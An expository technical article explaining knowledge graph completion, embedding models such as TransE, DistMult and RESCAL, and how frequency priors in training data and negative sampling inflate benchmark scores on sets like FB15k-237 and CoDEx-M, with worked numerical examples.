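# How frequency priors inflate the accuracy of knowledge graph embedding models

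## What knowledge graph completion is and how it is scored

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network. Its nodes, called entities, are things such as people, places and films, and a labelled link between two nodes records one fact about them. Freebase, Wikidata and YAGO are large public examples, and search engines and question-answering systems use such graphs. All of them are incomplete. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, 2020) reports that over 70% of the people in Freebase have no known place of birth. Knowledge graph completion, or link prediction, is the task of inferring missing facts from those already present. This is usually done with an embedding model, which learns a vector (a list of numbers) for every entity and every type of link, and uses these vectors to compute how plausible a new fact is.

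Researchers score such models on facts held back from training, and a model can score well just by favouring the most common answer. Rossi, Firmani and Merialdo (2021) give an example in *Knowledge Graph Embeddings or Bias Graph Embeddings?* from FB15k-237, a popular test set drawn from Freebase. One of its relations links a film to the currency of its budget. The answer is the US dollar in 1,164 of the 1,210 training facts with this relation and in 146 of the 151 test facts. The models' first guess was right for all 146 dollar facts and wrong for the other five.

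A program that answers "US dollar" to every question about the currency of a film's budget gets 146 of 151 right. That is 96.7% (calculated from the published counts), the same as the first-guess accuracy of the trained models. A model that has learned something about each film and a model that has learned only which currency is common would give the same answer in those 146 cases, so only the other five can distinguish them. The trained models got all five wrong, which suggests they have learned little about the films, although five is a small sample.

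### Triples, queries and scoring functions

A fact in the graph is a triple (h, r, t), where h is the head entity, r is the relation and t is the tail entity, as in (Barack Obama, nationality, United States). A query is a triple with one entity missing, either the tail, as in (Barack Obama, nationality, ?), or the head, as in (?, nationality, United States). Test sets contain both kinds, and everything below about tails also applies to heads, with the roles reversed.

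To answer a query (h, r, ?), an embedding model tries every entity in the graph as the tail. A scoring function f(h, r, t) turns the three vectors into a single number, higher for more plausible triples, and the model sorts the candidates by it. Models differ mainly in this function. TransE, from 2013, uses a distance:

f(h, r, t) = −‖**h** + **r** − **t**‖

TransE treats the relation's vector **r** as a displacement from the head's point, and the score is higher the closer this displacement lands to the tail's point. *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Akrami, Saeef and colleagues, 2020) lists relations in which many heads share a tail as one of several kinds that are difficult for TransE. If two films both fit the tail "dollar" perfectly, then **h₁** + **r** = **t** = **h₂** + **r**, so **h₁** = **h₂**, and the two films must have the same vector. Real models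 fit only approximately, so the films' vectors can differ somewhat.

DistMult multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the products:

f(h, r, t) = Σᵢ hᵢ rᵢ tᵢ

With **h** = (1, 2), **r** = (3, 0) and **t** = (4, 1), the DistMult score is 1·3·4 + 2·0·1 = 12. The relation's vector weights each coordinate, and here its zero removes the second coordinate from the score. Swapping head and tail doesn't change the sum, so DistMult treats every relation as symmetric and gives (United States, nationality, Barack Obama) the same score as the true triple, (Barack Obama, nationality, United States).

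Four other models recur in the experiments on this subject:

- RESCAL gives each relation a full matrix **R** and scores **h**ᵀ**R** **t**, so that every coordinate of the head can interact with every coordinate of the tail.
- ComplEx keeps DistMult's product but uses complex numbers, which lets it score the two directions of a relation differently.
- TuckER combines the three vectors through a core block of weights that all relations share.
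- ConvE, which Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, introduced, passes the head and relation vectors through a small convolutional network before comparing the result with the tail.

All of these functions take the head's vector as an input and allow a model to use it, but whether a trained model does so has to be tested.

### Training against negatives

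A knowledge graph holds only true statements, and a model trained only on these could score every triple highly. Researchers therefore create negatives, triples that they treat as false, usually by replacing the head or tail of a true triple with another entity, as in (Barack Obama, nationality, Peru). Some negatives turn out to be true, because a fact's absence from the graph shows only that nobody has recorded it. Safavi and Koutra (2020) call this the open-world assumption in *CoDEx*.

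Training starts from random vectors and adjusts them in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model separates true triples from negatives. The margin loss compares a true tail t with a false tail t′:

max(0, γ − f(h, r, t) + f(h, r, t′))

It falls to zero once the true triple leads by at least the margin γ. If γ is 1 and the scores are 3.0 and 2.5, the loss is 0.5 and the vectors still have to move. A logistic loss instead judges each triple separately as true or false. The cross-entropy loss treats the query as one large multiple-choice question:

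−log [ exp f(h, r, t) / Σₑ exp f(h, r, e) ]

The sum in the denominator runs over the candidate tails e, either all the entities in the graph or a sample of them. In a large search over training settings, Safavi and Koutra found that each of the five models they compared got its best ranking results with cross-entropy. They found no way of choosing negatives that was best for all five.

### From a ranking to a score

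Testing takes each held-back triple, hides one entity, and records where the model ranks the right answer among all entities. Many queries have several right answers, though. Rossi, Firmani and colleagues give the example of Barack Obama's children: a model asked for Natasha may put Malia first, and that is no mistake. Filtered ranking deals with this by removing the other answers known to be correct before counting:

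rank = 1 + the number of entities e with f(h, r, e) > f(h, r, t) and (h, r, e) not in the graph

"The graph" here means the training, validation and test triples together. Scoring also needs a rule for ties. If the right answer took the best rank among tied entities, a model that gave every entity the same score would get perfect results. Giving the right answer the average rank of the tied group avoids this. The choice matters for predictors that only count frequencies, because they give a score of zero to every entity that has never been a tail of the relation.

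The two most common summary metrics are mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is the average of 1/rank of the right answer over all test queries, and Hits@K, which is the share of queries whose right answer ranks in the top K.

| Query | Right answer | Raw rank | Other correct answers above it | Filtered rank | 1/rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (film A, budget currency, ?) | US dollar | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
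| (film B, budget currency, ?) | Japanese yen | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0.05 |
| (person C, language, ?) | Spanish | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |

The filtered MRR is (1.00 + 0.05 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.517. Hits@1 is 1/3 and Hits@10 is 2/3. Without filtering, the third query would contribute 0.25 and the MRR would be 0.433.

MRR depends mostly on ranks near the top of the list. Moving Spanish from rank 2 to rank 1 would add 0.167 to the average, while moving the yen from 20 to 10 would add 0.017. A model gains much more from ranking common answers first than it loses by ranking a rare answer 200th instead of 20th. Each test query also counts equally, so an answer that recurs in thousands of queries is counted thousands of times. In their 2020 comparison, Rossi and colleagues object to this equal weighting because a model can score well by fitting a few over-represented entities and ignoring the rest of the graph.

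### The standard test sets

Most of the evidence on frequency priors comes from six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Source | Entities | Relations | Training triples | Test triples | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FB15k | Freebase | 14,951 | 1,345 | 483,142 | 59,071 | A compact test set about well-covered entities |
| FB15k-237 | FB15k | 14,541 | 237 | 272,115 | 20,466 | FB15k without inverse and near-duplicate relations |
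| WN18RR | WordNet, a graph of English word meanings | 40,943 | 11 | 86,835 | 3,134 | The older WN18 without inverse relations |
| YAGO3-10 | YAGO3 | 123,182 | 37 | 1,079,040 | 5,000 | A larger set whose entities have at least ten relations each |
| CoDEx-M | Wikidata | 17,050 | 51 | 185,584 | 10,311 | A harder, more varied alternative to the Freebase sets |
| ogbl-wikikg2 | Wikidata | 2,500,604 | 535 | about 16.1 million | about 598,000 | A large test with a split by date |

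The sizes of the Freebase datasets come from *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference*, the 2015 paper in which Toutanova and Chen introduced FB15k-237. The sizes of WN18RR and YAGO3-10 come from Akrami and colleagues, those of CoDEx-M from Safavi and Koutra, who created it, and those of ogbl-wikikg2 from the survey *Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2023).

How researchers choose a dataset's facts affects how unevenly the answers are distributed. FB15k keeps the entities with the most facts in Freebase, and in the 2021 bias study Rossi and colleagues trace imbalances to this policy. For instance, the people in the Freebase sets tend to be American. YAGO3-10 consists mostly of attributes of people, such as citizenship, gender and profession, which have far fewer possible values than there are people. CoDEx-M keeps only entities with at least ten links, but its builders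 started from a broad list of subjects, from medicine to visual art, to avoid the Freebase sets' concentration on film, sport and awards.

ogbl-wikikg2 comes from *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020), a collection of large graph datasets, and its test facts are newer than its training facts. This is closer to real use, where a model has to supply facts that editors have not yet added. A split by date does not by itself remove a default answer, since a currency that dominates the older facts will probably dominate the newer ones too.

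### Shortcuts and the frequency prior

Machine-learning researchers call a rule like the constant dollar answer a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. In its toy example, a network is trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are always in the other two corners, so the network learns the positions. It does well on new pictures with the same layout but does no better than guessing when the shapes appear elsewhere.

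A test set with the same layout as the training set could not have shown whether the model had learned a rule based on shape or one based on position, because either rule solves it. The usual benchmarks for knowledge graphs have this defect because their builders draw training and test facts from the same pool, so an answer that is common in the training set is also common in the test set.

Geirhos and colleagues also describe a medical case very similar to the film budget example. A classifier seemed to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans, but did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token in the scan, and combined that with the hospital's rate of pneumonia. In the same way, a model can complete facts without regard to the head by recognising the relation and predicting its most common tail.

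The frequency prior makes this exact. It is the share of a relation's training triples that have t as their tail:

P(t|r) = (training triples with relation r and tail t) / (training triples with relation r)

For film budgets and the dollar, P(t|r) is 1,164/1,210, or 96.2%. The numerator is the tail-relation count. An entity's degree, by contrast, is the number of training triples in which it appears under any relation, as head or tail. The United States has a very high degree in FB15k-237, but its prior as a budget currency is zero. A frequency baseline is a predictor that ranks candidates by P(t|r) without learned vectors.

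Most film budgets in the graph are in dollars, so a model with no other information about a film should use this prior and predict dollars. The prior becomes a shortcut when the graph contains evidence about the particular film and the model doesn't use it. The score is then misleading as a measure of what the model has learned about films.

Two other shortcuts to a right answer have received more attention than the frequency prior and, unlike it, depend on the head. The older criticism concerns inverse relations. If the training set contains (cat, hypernym, feline), meaning that "feline" is the broader term, then the test triple (feline, hyponym, cat) states the same fact in reverse. Toutanova and Chen found that the training set already directly links the two entities in almost 81% of FB15k's test triples and 94% of WN18's. Dettmers and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that finds pairs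 of inverse relations and looks up the reversed fact. It reached an MRR of 0.963 on WN18 and 0.660 on FB15k, slightly above their own neural model on both. The rule scored only 0.010 on FB15k-237, but it scored 0.35 on WN18RR because the clean-up had left in symmetric relations such as "similar to".

Near-duplicate relations are a second source of test leakage. In YAGO3-10, the relations "is affiliated to" and "plays for" connect largely the same pairs of athletes and teams, so a training fact with one relation often reveals a test fact with the other. According to Akrami and colleagues, these two relations make up more than 63% of the test set. RotatE, a model that represents relations as rotations, has an MRR of 0.612 on them and 0.304 on the rest. Dettmers and colleagues had recommended YAGO3-10 as a robust benchmark after their rule scored only 0.01 on it, but the rule was designed to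 detect reversed facts and could not detect duplicates that run in the same direction.

Changing the head of the query distinguishes these leaks from the frequency prior. A rule that looks up a reversed or duplicate fact uses the athlete named in the query, so it may return a different team for a different athlete. A predictor that follows P(t|r) returns the same list for every head, apart from the answers that filtering removes. Some cases are borderline, such as relations in which every head takes the same fixed set of tails.

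Removing the leaks also leaves the frequency prior in place. To build FB15k-237, Toutanova and Chen started with the 401 most frequent relations of FB15k. Where two relations shared at least 97% of their entity pairs, in the same or the reverse order, they kept only one, which left 237. They then deleted every validation and test triple whose two entities had a direct link in the training set. This procedure doesn't correct for how unevenly a relation's tails are distributed, so it leaves unchanged a relation whose tail is the dollar 96% of the time. In their own experiments, a model that used only entity frequencies reached an MRR of 0.235 on the cleaned set, against 0.266 for the best embedding model trained without text. By the criteria of the 2021 bias study, about a tenth of the test predictions in FB15k-237 are artificially easy.

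## How training puts tail frequencies into an embedding model

The usual training losses push an embedding model to learn the frequency prior, because they fall when the model gives each relation's tails probabilities that match their frequencies in the training set. They fall further when the model also uses the head. Splitting an answer's probability into a part due to tail frequency and a part due to the head shows how much each contributes.

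### The prior term and the head term

Let P(t|h, r) be the probability that t is the answer to the query (h, r, ?). Multiplying and dividing it by the frequency prior, then taking logarithms, gives

log P(t|h, r) = log P(t|r) + log [ P(t|h, r) / P(t|r) ]

The prior term, log P(t|r), is the same for every head. The head term is positive when the head makes t more likely than it is for the relation in general, negative when it makes t less likely, and zero when the head is uninformative. For instance, if 5% of all films have budgets in yen but the chance is 35% for a film with a Japanese co-producer, then for that film log 0.35 = log 0.05 + log 7, or −1.05 = −3.00 + 1.95. (All logarithms here are natural, and their unit is the nat.)

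The cross-entropy loss is minus the log-probability that the model gives to the right answer, so raising either term for right answers lowers the loss. A model that ignores the head can get its average loss on a relation no lower than the entropy of the tails, which is the average of −log P(t|r). Using the head can reduce the loss further by at most the mutual information, which is the average of the head term over the relation's triples.

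An invented example shows how unequal these contributions can be. A graph has 10,000 entities, and one of its relations has five possible tails. Tail A accounts for 80% of the relation's triples, and B, C, D and E account for 5% each. Each head has one correct tail, and tied candidates each receive the mean of their ranks. The figures below are calculated from these assumptions.

| What the model has learned | Average loss (nats) | Hits@1 | MRR |
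| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing: all 10,000 entities are equally likely | 9.21 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| Which five entities can be tails | 1.61 | 0 | 0.333 |
| The frequency prior | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.857 |
| The right tail for every head | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Learning the prior reduces the loss from 9.21 to 0.78 nats, a drop of about 92%, before the model uses the head entity. Most of that drop, 7.60 nats, comes from learning which entities can be tails, and only 0.83 from learning how common each one is. By contrast, the frequencies among the five tails account for all of the Hits@1 score. The MRR of 0.857 comes from rank 1 on 80% of the queries and a mean rank of 3.5 on the other 20%, where the four rare tails tie for places 2 to 5.

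For a relation with 1,000 equally common tails, the prior would remove only 2.30 of the 9.21 nats, or 25%, and the model would have to use the head to remove the rest. The shortcut therefore helps most on relations such as currency or gender, which have few tails and one or two that dominate.

The gradient of the loss suggests why a model tends to learn the prior first. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a candidate's score is the model's probability for that candidate, minus 1 if the candidate is the right answer. At the start, the model gives A a probability of 0.0001. Since A is the tail of 80% of the relation's triples, the triples push its score up by 0.80 on average. Once the model reproduces the prior, each triple with tail A pushes A's score up by 0.20, and each of the others pushes it down by 0.80. There are four times as many triples with tail A, so the pushes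 cancel, and only changes that distinguish between heads can still lower the loss.

A film's vector is fitted to less data than the vectors for the budget relation and the dollar. Every training triple about a film's budget helps to fit the relation's vector, and almost all of them help to fit the dollar's, but only the facts about a particular film help to fit that film's vector.

A flexible model can beat the prior on its training triples by memorising them, because each film usually has one recorded currency. Memorising doesn't help with a test query, whose answer is missing from the training set. Kamigaito and Hayashi (2022), in *Comprehensive Analysis of Negative Sampling in Knowledge Graph Representation Learning*, distinguish the observed distribution, in which a triple occurs at most once, from the true distribution behind it. To answer a new query, the model has to combine the relation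 and tail vectors, which carry the prior, with the film's vector, which is learned from the film's other facts. If those facts add nothing useful, the answer depends on the prior alone.

### What negative sampling leaves in the score

Cross-entropy over every entity takes a lot of computation on a large graph, so many implementations use a logistic loss with k sampled negatives for each true triple. The distribution they sample negatives from, q(t), determines whether the score includes the prior.

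Consider one query and one candidate t with score s. The candidate turns up as the true answer with probability P(t|h, r) and as a negative k·q(t) times on average. Its expected contribution to the loss is

−P(t|h, r) log σ(s) − k·q(t) log σ(−s)

where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Setting the derivative to zero gives σ(s) = P(t|h, r) / [P(t|h, r) + k·q(t)], and solving for s gives

s = log P(t|h, r) − log [k·q(t)]

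Kamigaito and Hayashi (2021) prove this result in *Unified Interpretation of Softmax Cross-Entropy and Negative Sampling* and derive its consequences for different choices of q. If negatives are sampled uniformly, k·q(t) is the same for every entity, so subtracting its logarithm shifts all scores equally and does not change the ranking. The score then contains all of log P(t|h, r), including the prior, and the model has the same target distribution as under cross-entropy. Many implementations also divide the negative part of the loss by k or add a margin to the score, but Kamigaito and Hayashi showed in 2022 that neither changes this target.

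If the negatives instead come from P(t|r), the prior cancels:

s = log [ P(t|h, r) / P(t|r) ] − log k

Only the head term and a constant remain. This extends the published result of Kamigaito and Hayashi, who treat the case where the negatives follow each entity's overall frequency P(t). In that case, with k = 1, the score becomes the pointwise mutual information between the query and the tail.

The next table applies both formulas to a head from the invented relation. For this head, B is seven times as likely as usual, but A is still the most likely answer. The scores omit constants.

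| Tail | P(t given r) | P(t given h, r) | Score with uniform negatives | Score with negatives from the prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.47 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.35 | −1.05 | 1.95 |
| C, D and E, each | 0.05 | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.00 |

The model ranks A first and is right half the time with uniform negatives, but with negatives drawn from the prior P(t|r) it ranks B first and A last of the five, and is right 35% of the time. The second set of scores better describes what the head contributes, but it is less useful for guessing the tail unless someone adds log P(t|r) back when using the model. Negatives drawn only from P(t|r) also never include an entity that has not been a tail of the relation, so training would not teach the model to reject such entities.

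In experiments, frequency-based negatives have done little to raise scores. Kamigaito and Hayashi found in preliminary runs that training with them did not improve link prediction, which they attribute to the drastic change such negatives make to the data distribution. Using them in a warm-up before ordinary training also made little difference. RESCAL's MRR on FB15k-237 was 0.343 after such a warm-up and 0.342 after one with uniform negatives.

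*A Survey on Knowledge Graphs* (2020) describes uniform replacement as the most widely applied method, so the usual practice keeps the prior. Uniform replacement also slows learning from the head. In the invented relation, a uniform negative has a 4 in 10,000 chance of being one of the other four possible tails. Even with 100 negatives per triple, only about 4% of training triples would be paired with a plausible wrong answer. For the rest, the model only has to distinguish a currency from random people or places, which it can already do using the prior.

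Measurements from training runs are consistent with this. *NSCaching* (2018) reports that only a few negatives have high scores, so most uniformly sampled ones produce almost no gradient. *Entity Aware Negative Sampling with Auxiliary Loss of False Negative Prediction* (2022) describes a TransE model trained on FB15k-237 with uniform negatives. After 100,000 steps, a softmax over the negatives' scores gave the 64 highest-scoring ones more than 80% of the total weight. Random negatives are also easy to beat in testing. On the full Freebase graph, models rank the true answer above 10,000 of them more than half the time, which *PyTorch-BigGraph* (2019) attributes to ranking by degree.

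Self-adversarial sampling, which came into use with RotatE in 2019, picks harder negatives by favouring entities that the model currently scores highly. By the approximation of Kamigaito and Hayashi, its target is a mixture of the original distribution and a uniform one:

(1 − λ) P(t|h, r) + λ/N

N is the number of entities and λ is the weight of the uniform part. Label smoothing, which gives every wrong answer a small share of the probability in the cross-entropy loss, has the same target. If λ is 0.3, a tail with probability 0.80 gets a target of 0.56, and one with 0.05 gets 0.035. Mixing in a uniform distribution never changes the candidates' order, so if the approximation holds, neither method removes the preference for common tails.

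The margin loss preserves the order of the frequencies but not their size. For scores that ignore the head, the loss on the pair A and B is smallest when A leads by exactly the margin γ. Increasing a smaller lead reduces the loss on the 80% of triples with tail A by more than it raises the loss on the 5% with tail B, while increasing the lead beyond γ only raises the loss on the triples with tail B. The best lead would still be γ if A were twice as common as B instead of sixteen times.

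These results describe the minimum of each loss, which real training may not reach. With TuckER on FB15k-237, Kamigaito and Hayashi obtained an MRR of 0.257 with uniform negatives and 0.338 with cross-entropy, even though the two losses have the same target distribution. They attributed the difference to underfitting, because the negative-sampling loss penalises deviations less. With ComplEx, the scores were much closer, at 0.296 and 0.300.

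TransE's scores are also limited because a negative distance can't exceed zero. Kamigaito and Hayashi (2022) show that, with uniform negatives, a distance-based model is guaranteed to be able to reach the optimum only if the margin is at least log N, which is 10.62 for WN18RR. Earlier work used a margin of 6.0, at which every tail with a probability above about 1% (e⁶/40,943) has the same ideal score of zero, so some frequency information would be lost. Raising the margin to 10.62 improved the MRR only slightly, which suggests that the ceiling matters little in practice.

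Giving triples with common tails less weight in training also weakens the prior. The code released with RotatE weights each triple by 1/√(n₁ + n₂), where n₁ is the number of training triples with the same head and relation, and n₂ is the number with the same relation and tail. If the invented relation has 1,000 triples, each with a different head, this weighting reduces A's effective share from 80% to about 50% and raises each of the other four to about 12%, so A is still the default answer.

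On FB15k-237, Kamigaito and Hayashi found that this weighting raised ComplEx's MRR from 0.224 to 0.322 but barely changed TransE's, which went from 0.330 to 0.329. The ComplEx gain is weak evidence that the prior had been holding the model back, because the unweighted runs used settings that other researchers had tuned for weighted training. Also, a variant that weights each triple only by how often its query occurs, and so does not discount common tails in tail queries, did equally well at 0.327. These figures come from the original version of the paper. *Subsampling for Knowledge Graph Embedding Explained* (2022) cites an erratum to it.

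### Where the prior sits in the vectors

Some models give each entity a learned bias term, which tends to track its degree, but most scoring functions have no separate term for frequencies, so the vectors have to encode them. The algebra in this part follows directly from the scoring functions and is not a published result.

Let **μ** be the average head vector over a relation's training triples, and write each head as this average plus a deviation, **h** = **μ** + **δ**. RESCAL's score then splits exactly in two:

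**h**ᵀ**R** **t** = **μ**ᵀ**R** **t** + **δ**ᵀ**R** **t**

The head-independent part, **μ**ᵀ**R** **t**, is the average score of the tail over all the relation's heads. The head-specific part, **δ**ᵀ**R** **t**, averages to zero over those heads. The same split works for DistMult, ComplEx and TuckER, whose scores are also linear in the head's vector. It doesn't work for ConvE, because ConvE passes the head's vector through non-linear layers.

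Suppose a DistMult model has two films with vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), a relation vector (1, 1), and tail vectors (1, 1) for the dollar and (0, −1) for the yen. The average film vector is (3, 0), which gives the dollar a score of 3 and the yen a score of 0. The second film deviates from the average by (0, −1), which adds −1 to the dollar's score and +1 to the yen's. The final scores are 2 and 1, so the model ranks the dollar first even though the film's deviation favours the yen. Researchers can remove these deviations from a trained model by replacing each head vector with the average, which leaves only the average film's ranking.

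The head-independent part is close to the log of the prior, but not equal to it. If the scores match log P(t|h, r), the head-independent part is an average of logs over heads, whereas log P(t|r) is the log of an average. A tail with probability 0.9 for half the heads and 0.1 for the other half has a prior of 0.5, whose log is −0.69, but its average log-probability is −1.20. The two values are equal only when the tail has the same probability for every head.

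For TransE with squared distance, expanding the square gives

−‖**h** + **r** − **t**‖² = −‖**μ** + **r** − **t**‖² + 2**δ**·**t** + terms that do not involve **t**

The last terms are the same for every candidate, so they can't affect the ranking. The other two terms are a preference for tails close to the point **μ** + **r**, which is the same for every head, and a dot product between the tail and the head's deviation. The first gives the relation a default ranking of tails, and the second adjusts that ranking for each head. Common tails can score well for every head by lying near **μ** + **r**. Because the dot product doesn't contain the relation's vector **r**, changing **r** shifts each tail's score by the same amount for every head, apart from terms common to all tails.

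Douglas, Simkin and colleagues (2021), in *What is Learned in Knowledge Graph Embeddings?*, trained RE, a model with only a head-independent part, which scores a tail by the dot product of its vector with the relation's vector. On FB15k-237, with 500 randomly drawn wrong answers per query, RE reached an MRR of 0.298, against 0.50 for RotatE in the same test. Some of RotatE's accuracy must therefore come from information about the head, but the difference doesn't measure how much, because the head-dependent and head-independent parts both favour the correct answer to many queries.

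The number of dimensions in the vectors may also affect the balance between the head-independent and head-specific parts of the scores. In a table of one relation's scores, with a row for each head and a column for each tail, the head-independent part is the same in every row, so one dimension can represent it. Representing this part for all 237 relations of FB15k-237 takes at most 237 dimensions. The head-specific part can differ in every row and may need far more.

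DistMult, ComplEx, RESCAL, TuckER and ConvE all score tails by a dot product with a query vector. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction*, Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini (2026) prove that such a model needs at least N − 1 dimensions to be able to produce every possible ranking of N entities, or 14,540 for FB15k-237. By their construction, 1,185 are enough to separate the true from the false triples in that graph. Their theorems concern the score as a whole and don't divide it into a prior and a head-specific part. The ranks calculated above suggest that a small model would lose the head-specific part first, but this inference isn't from their paper.

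Dimension does not seem to be the main constraint on FB15k-237. The best standard model that Badreddine and colleagues trained had an MRR of 0.321 with 200 dimensions and 0.331 with 1,000. They found a clearer limit on denser biomedical graphs. On ogbl-biokg, for example, DistMult's MRR rose from 0.801 to 0.837 when they replaced its output with a mixture of four softmax distributions, which removes the rank limit. They also note that low rank matters less when a query, such as one about a film's currency, calls for a single best answer.

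### Whether relying on the prior is a fault

Using the prior can be reasonable. In the invented relation, any other fixed answer would lower Hits@1 from 0.80 to 0.05. Evidence about the head should change the answer only if it outweighs the prior. In the example above, the head made B seven times as likely as usual, but A was still the better guess.

This defence depends on the frequencies being the same in use as in training. Kamigaito and Hayashi compared the answer distributions of the training and test sets using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ. The difference was much larger on one of the two benchmarks, FB15k-237 and WN18RR, but they judged it too small on both to make frequency-based negatives worthwhile. That supports using the prior on these benchmarks, but it provides little evidence about other uses, since the training and test sets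 come from the same pool.

The frequencies may instead reflect how someone chose the data. A prior for nationality learned from the Freebase datasets, which over-represent Americans, would bias a model that has to complete facts about people worldwide. The decomposition shows that correcting this only requires replacing the prior term, provided the heads that go with each tail are still typical of that tail. Suppose that when the model is used, A and B each account for 30% of the invented relation's facts, and C, D and E share the other 40% equally. Multiplying the new priors by the old ratios P(t|h, r)/P(t|r) and rescaling gives the head from the table a probability of 78% for B and 7% for A, which changes the best answer even though the evidence about the head is the same.

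A model that has learned only the prior can't benefit from this correction. Its ratios all equal 1, so its corrected output would just be the new prior, with A and B tied at 30%. Two models with the same benchmark accuracy could therefore differ greatly in how well they adapt to other data.

A split by date partially tests whether frequencies last, but Douglas and colleagues point out that the way editors add facts may also change over time. The relation for languages that a person speaks or writes is over-represented in the ogbl-wikikg2 test set. It contributes about 0.10 of the 0.23 tail MRR they obtained by ranking with P(t|r) alone, so nearly half of the prior's apparent value on that benchmark depends on one relation being common among the newly added facts.

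An accurate prior can also be unhelpful if the user wants answers that are not already well known, as drug researchers may when looking for genes to target. In *Pseudo-Riemannian Embedding Models for Multi-Relational Graph Representations*, Paliwal, Brayne and colleagues (2022) gave each entity in a biomedical graph a bias term, then scaled these terms after training to favour or penalise well-connected genes. When they strongly favoured such genes, the top ten for breast cancer included TNF and TP53, which are associated with cancer in general. Without this scaling, the model ranked several genes specific to breast cancer highly, such as RAD51. When they penalised well-connected genes, the list included five genes they considered understudied and interesting, such as DTX3, but also two they considered irrelevant.

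Paliwal and colleagues describe this as trading accuracy for novelty. Their evidence is a qualitative reading of three short lists for one disease. The bias terms also reflect a gene's degree in the whole graph, not how often it is the answer for one relation. The lists still illustrate a use in which the most probable answers are the least valuable, because researchers already know them.

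## What a predictor scores when it uses frequencies alone

Training tends to teach an embedding model the frequency prior, but the theory doesn't show how much of a benchmark score comes from that prior. The simplest way to find out is to score a predictor that uses only the prior. Safavi and Koutra did this in 2020 with a baseline that needs only a table of counts, and compared it with a strong embedding model on FB15k-237 and their own CoDEx-M.

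### The CoDEx baseline

To answer a query (h, r, ?), the baseline takes three steps:

1. It scores every entity by P(t|r), its share of the relation's training triples.
2. It drops the tails that the training set already records for this head and relation. If that leaves no candidates, it goes back to the frequencies from step 1.
3. It gives entities with equal scores the mean of their ranks.

Suppose a relation for spoken languages has 100 training triples: 50 with English, 20 with French, 20 with Spanish and 10 with Hindi. The training set already records that the person in the query speaks English, and the right answer is Spanish. The baseline therefore drops English, which leaves French and Spanish tied for ranks 1 and 2. Spanish gets rank 1.5, which adds 0.667 to the sum of reciprocal ranks.

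Filtered ranking already removes the known tails, so step 2 rarely changes the result. The rule for ties matters more. If a relation in FB15k-237 has only two tails in the training set and the right answer is a third entity, that entity ties with the 14,538 others that have never been a tail of the relation. Its mean rank is 7,272, so the baseline scores almost zero on the query. If ties were instead resolved in favor of the right answer, it would rank 3 and the baseline would get a reciprocal rank of 0.333, even though it can't distinguish the right answer from the other tied entities.

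| Test set | Baseline MRR | Embedding model | Its MRR | Gain | Median gain per relation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FB15k-237 | 0.236 | RESCAL | 0.356 | 0.120 | 8.27 points |
| CoDEx-M | 0.135 | ComplEx | 0.337 | 0.202 | 20.04 points |

A point here is 0.01 of MRR. The baseline's MRR is 66% of the embedding model's on FB15k-237 and 40% on CoDEx-M (calculated from the table). The RESCAL model came from what Safavi and Koutra describe as the largest tuning study of such models at the time, so the baseline was not compared with a weak model.

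The gain on FB15k-237 is also very uneven. It was below five points for nearly 40% of the test set, and zero or negative for 15%. Since the overall average is 12 points, the remaining 60% or so must average a gain of about 17 points or more. RESCAL therefore learned much more than frequencies for some relations and almost nothing beyond them for others. Where the gain is negative, the model did worse than a table of counts, so either it learned the frequencies imperfectly or weak evidence about the head overrode them.

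Embedding models have moved further ahead of frequency models over time. In 2015, Toutanova and Chen's frequency model scored almost the same on FB15k-237 as the CoDEx baseline, but their best embedding model trained without text beat the frequency model by only 0.031. If the two set-ups are comparable, the margin had nearly quadrupled by 2020.

### Skewed relations

Safavi and Koutra traced the baseline's good results on FB15k-237 to two kinds of relation. In the first, one entity dominates the answers, as in the gender relation, where 78.41% of the tails are "male". Eleven relations, including one that gives the category of a topic's web page, have only one tail in the whole dataset. They account for 3.22% of all tail queries, and the baseline answers these perfectly, as would any model that had learned the tail for each relation. In total, 15.98% of the test triples in FB15k-237 have a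 relation in which a single head or tail accounts for at least half of the triples, compared with 1.26% in CoDEx-M.

A small gain over the baseline on a skewed relation doesn't show that the model didn't use the head, because the baseline may already score close to the maximum. If every gender tail other than "male" is "female" and the test set has the same proportions as the training set, the baseline ranks the right answer first for 78.41% of tail queries and second for the rest, for an MRR of 0.892. A model that ranked the right answer first every time would improve on that by only 0.108.

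Head queries dilute this further. The right answer to (?, gender, male) is a person whose gender appears only in the test set. If each person has one recorded gender, that person is never the head of a gender triple in training, so the baseline gives them a score of zero and a rank in the thousands. An embedding model also has little chance of picking out one man from all the others. If both score close to zero on head queries, the largest possible gain for the relation as a whole is about 5.4 points. The baseline's overall MRR of 0.236 thus averages over tail queries it answers almost perfectly and head queries it can't answer at all.

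### Relations with a fixed set of answers

About 12.7% of test queries in FB15k-237 involve a relation that links every head to the same set of tails. Safavi and Koutra give the example of a relation that links travel destinations to the months for which Freebase has climate data. Each destination has the same twelve tails, January to December, split across the training, validation and test sets.

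No month is more common than another, so P(t|r) gives them all the same score. Suppose that for one destination the training set has ten months, the validation set has March and the test set has July. Before filtering, July ties with the eleven other months and has a mean rank of 6.5, which gives a reciprocal rank of 0.154. Filtered ranking removes the other eleven months because they are also correct answers. July is then the only month left, and since no other entity has been a tail of this relation, it ranks first and has a reciprocal rank of 1.

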